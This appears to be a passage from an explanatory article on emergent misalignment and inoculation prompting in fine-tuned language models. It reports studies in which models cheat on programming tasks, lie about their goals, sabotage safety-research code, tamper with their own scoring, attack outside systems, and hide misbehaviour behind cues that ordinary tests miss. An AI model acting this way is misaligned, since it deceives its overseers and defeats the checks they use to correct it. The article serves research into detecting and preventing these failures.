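The simplest experiment used mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. The instruction already made Spanish likely, so training on the examples did little to make the model speak Spanish by default.

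For insecure code, the instruction added to the training data was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on the insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unpopular tastes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a reduction in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Models trained with the instruction still wrote insecure code when it was absent. A narrow solution therefore exists, and adding one sentence to the training data is enough to make training favour it.

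The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning subtle errors in the code worked, while a nearly identical one mentioning only writing code didn't. A developer who hasn't noticed the flaws in the training data wouldn't know to mention them. However, the general instruction about malice helped even with the recorder solos, which contained nothing obviously malicious.

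Wichers and colleagues tested the same method in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one experiment, they asked for brevity during training and rewarded replies that were playful and brief. The model became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training, but learned almost none of the brevity. However, the method also made two of the six models in their experiments more willing to carry out explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes.

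### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in the model, where a cue can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then prompted the model with harmless instructions instead, such as one to seek the truth. Some of these brought back misaligned answers, though they had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

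In another case, the training dataset included 90 innocent answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as those examples. The researchers inoculated the model by training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most training runs, the model then almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but it did so nearly every time when they put the instruction back. In some models, the claim also returned with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, which has the opposite meaning but shares many of the same words.

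Other repairs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Mixing good examples into the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues tested both kinds of repair with ordinary helpful conversations as the good examples, then asked questions with and without a cue from the harmful data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-4o.

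| Training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | About 0.1 or less | 0.41 |
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A bored user is on a fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |

The second row shows that 10,000 good examples removed almost all of the problem, even with the cue. The first row is more worrying, because a developer who tested that model with ordinary questions would have seen little wrong. A developer who knows about the insecure code can test for it, but one who doesn't know what is wrong with the data is unlikely to guess the cue.

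Inoculation works better when the training examples resemble what the model would write itself. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on false answers to trivia questions and then saw the inoculation instruction again when tested on unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the training replies came from another model and 11.6% when they were its own. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

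### Cheating during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model can therefore discover specification gaming without being given bad examples. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether cheating on programming tasks spreads to other behaviour.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to lie about its goals and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself, though nobody had trained it to do either. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

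Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. This fits the explanation based on implied intent, since cheating is disobedience only when it has been forbidden. Dubiński and colleagues give the reduction as 75–90% and note that Anthropic tested the model without the permission in the prompt. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, the two conditions that made inoculation more reliable in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic says it now uses the method when training Claude.

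*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by an independent group, has since reproduced the main result in a simple public set-up. Learning to cheat led to wider misalignment, which was reduced by inoculation prompting and by using tasks without the loopholes. The researchers also tried a different form of inoculation, training the model on synthetic documents to instil a belief. The model seemed to accept the belief, but its misbehaviour spread anyway.

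Training a model to cheat doesn't always make it malicious in general. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive but scored 0% on the study's main misalignment test. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, trained on 80 kinds of task with known loopholes. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal answers and tampered with its own scoring. It never made such attacks before this training. But when a test had no obvious scorer, the model appeared aligned.

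This model seems to have learned to pursue a high score by almost any means, which is broader than cheating on programming tasks but narrower than general malice. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that similar training contributed to the real break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Their experiment makes that plausible, but it can't show what caused those incidents.

### How common the effect is, and what to call it

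Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with downloadable weights. They compared a version of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code, to subtract any harm that fine-tuning on code causes in general. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with one of the two seeds.

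The rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues' 20% came from eight questions they selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance. That would still be far too high for a product, given that the original model gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

Insecure code may also be unusually weak at producing the effect in smaller models. According to Wang and colleagues, another team reached a 40% misalignment rate in a model with 14 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on bad advice. The two results are compatible because the rate depends on the dataset as well as the model.

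Format affects misalignment more than one would expect if fine-tuning changed a model's general character. Asking for answers as Python code raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in reply length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

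Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training for too long. In five of seven cases, they could stop early enough to avoid measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But Betley and colleagues had found that a different model kept improving at the task as misalignment appeared, and they doubted that stopping early would help. Developers can easily test this by saving copies of the model during training, but they need a good test of misalignment to know which copy to keep.

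Some of the harm may come from damage to earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. It describes the cause of the broad effect as unsettled.

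Researchers also disagree about whether "misalignment" is the right word. Betley and colleagues defend it in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, arguing that the answers clearly conflict with human values. The article describes the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, so the word shouldn't suggest a model with a plan. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which includes malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not a wish for more power alone. Some answers are hard to classify under any definition. One model, trained on insecure code without earlier training as an assistant, answered a question with a line of code that displays "join my cult". Betley and colleagues note that this could count as misalignment or as more insecure code.
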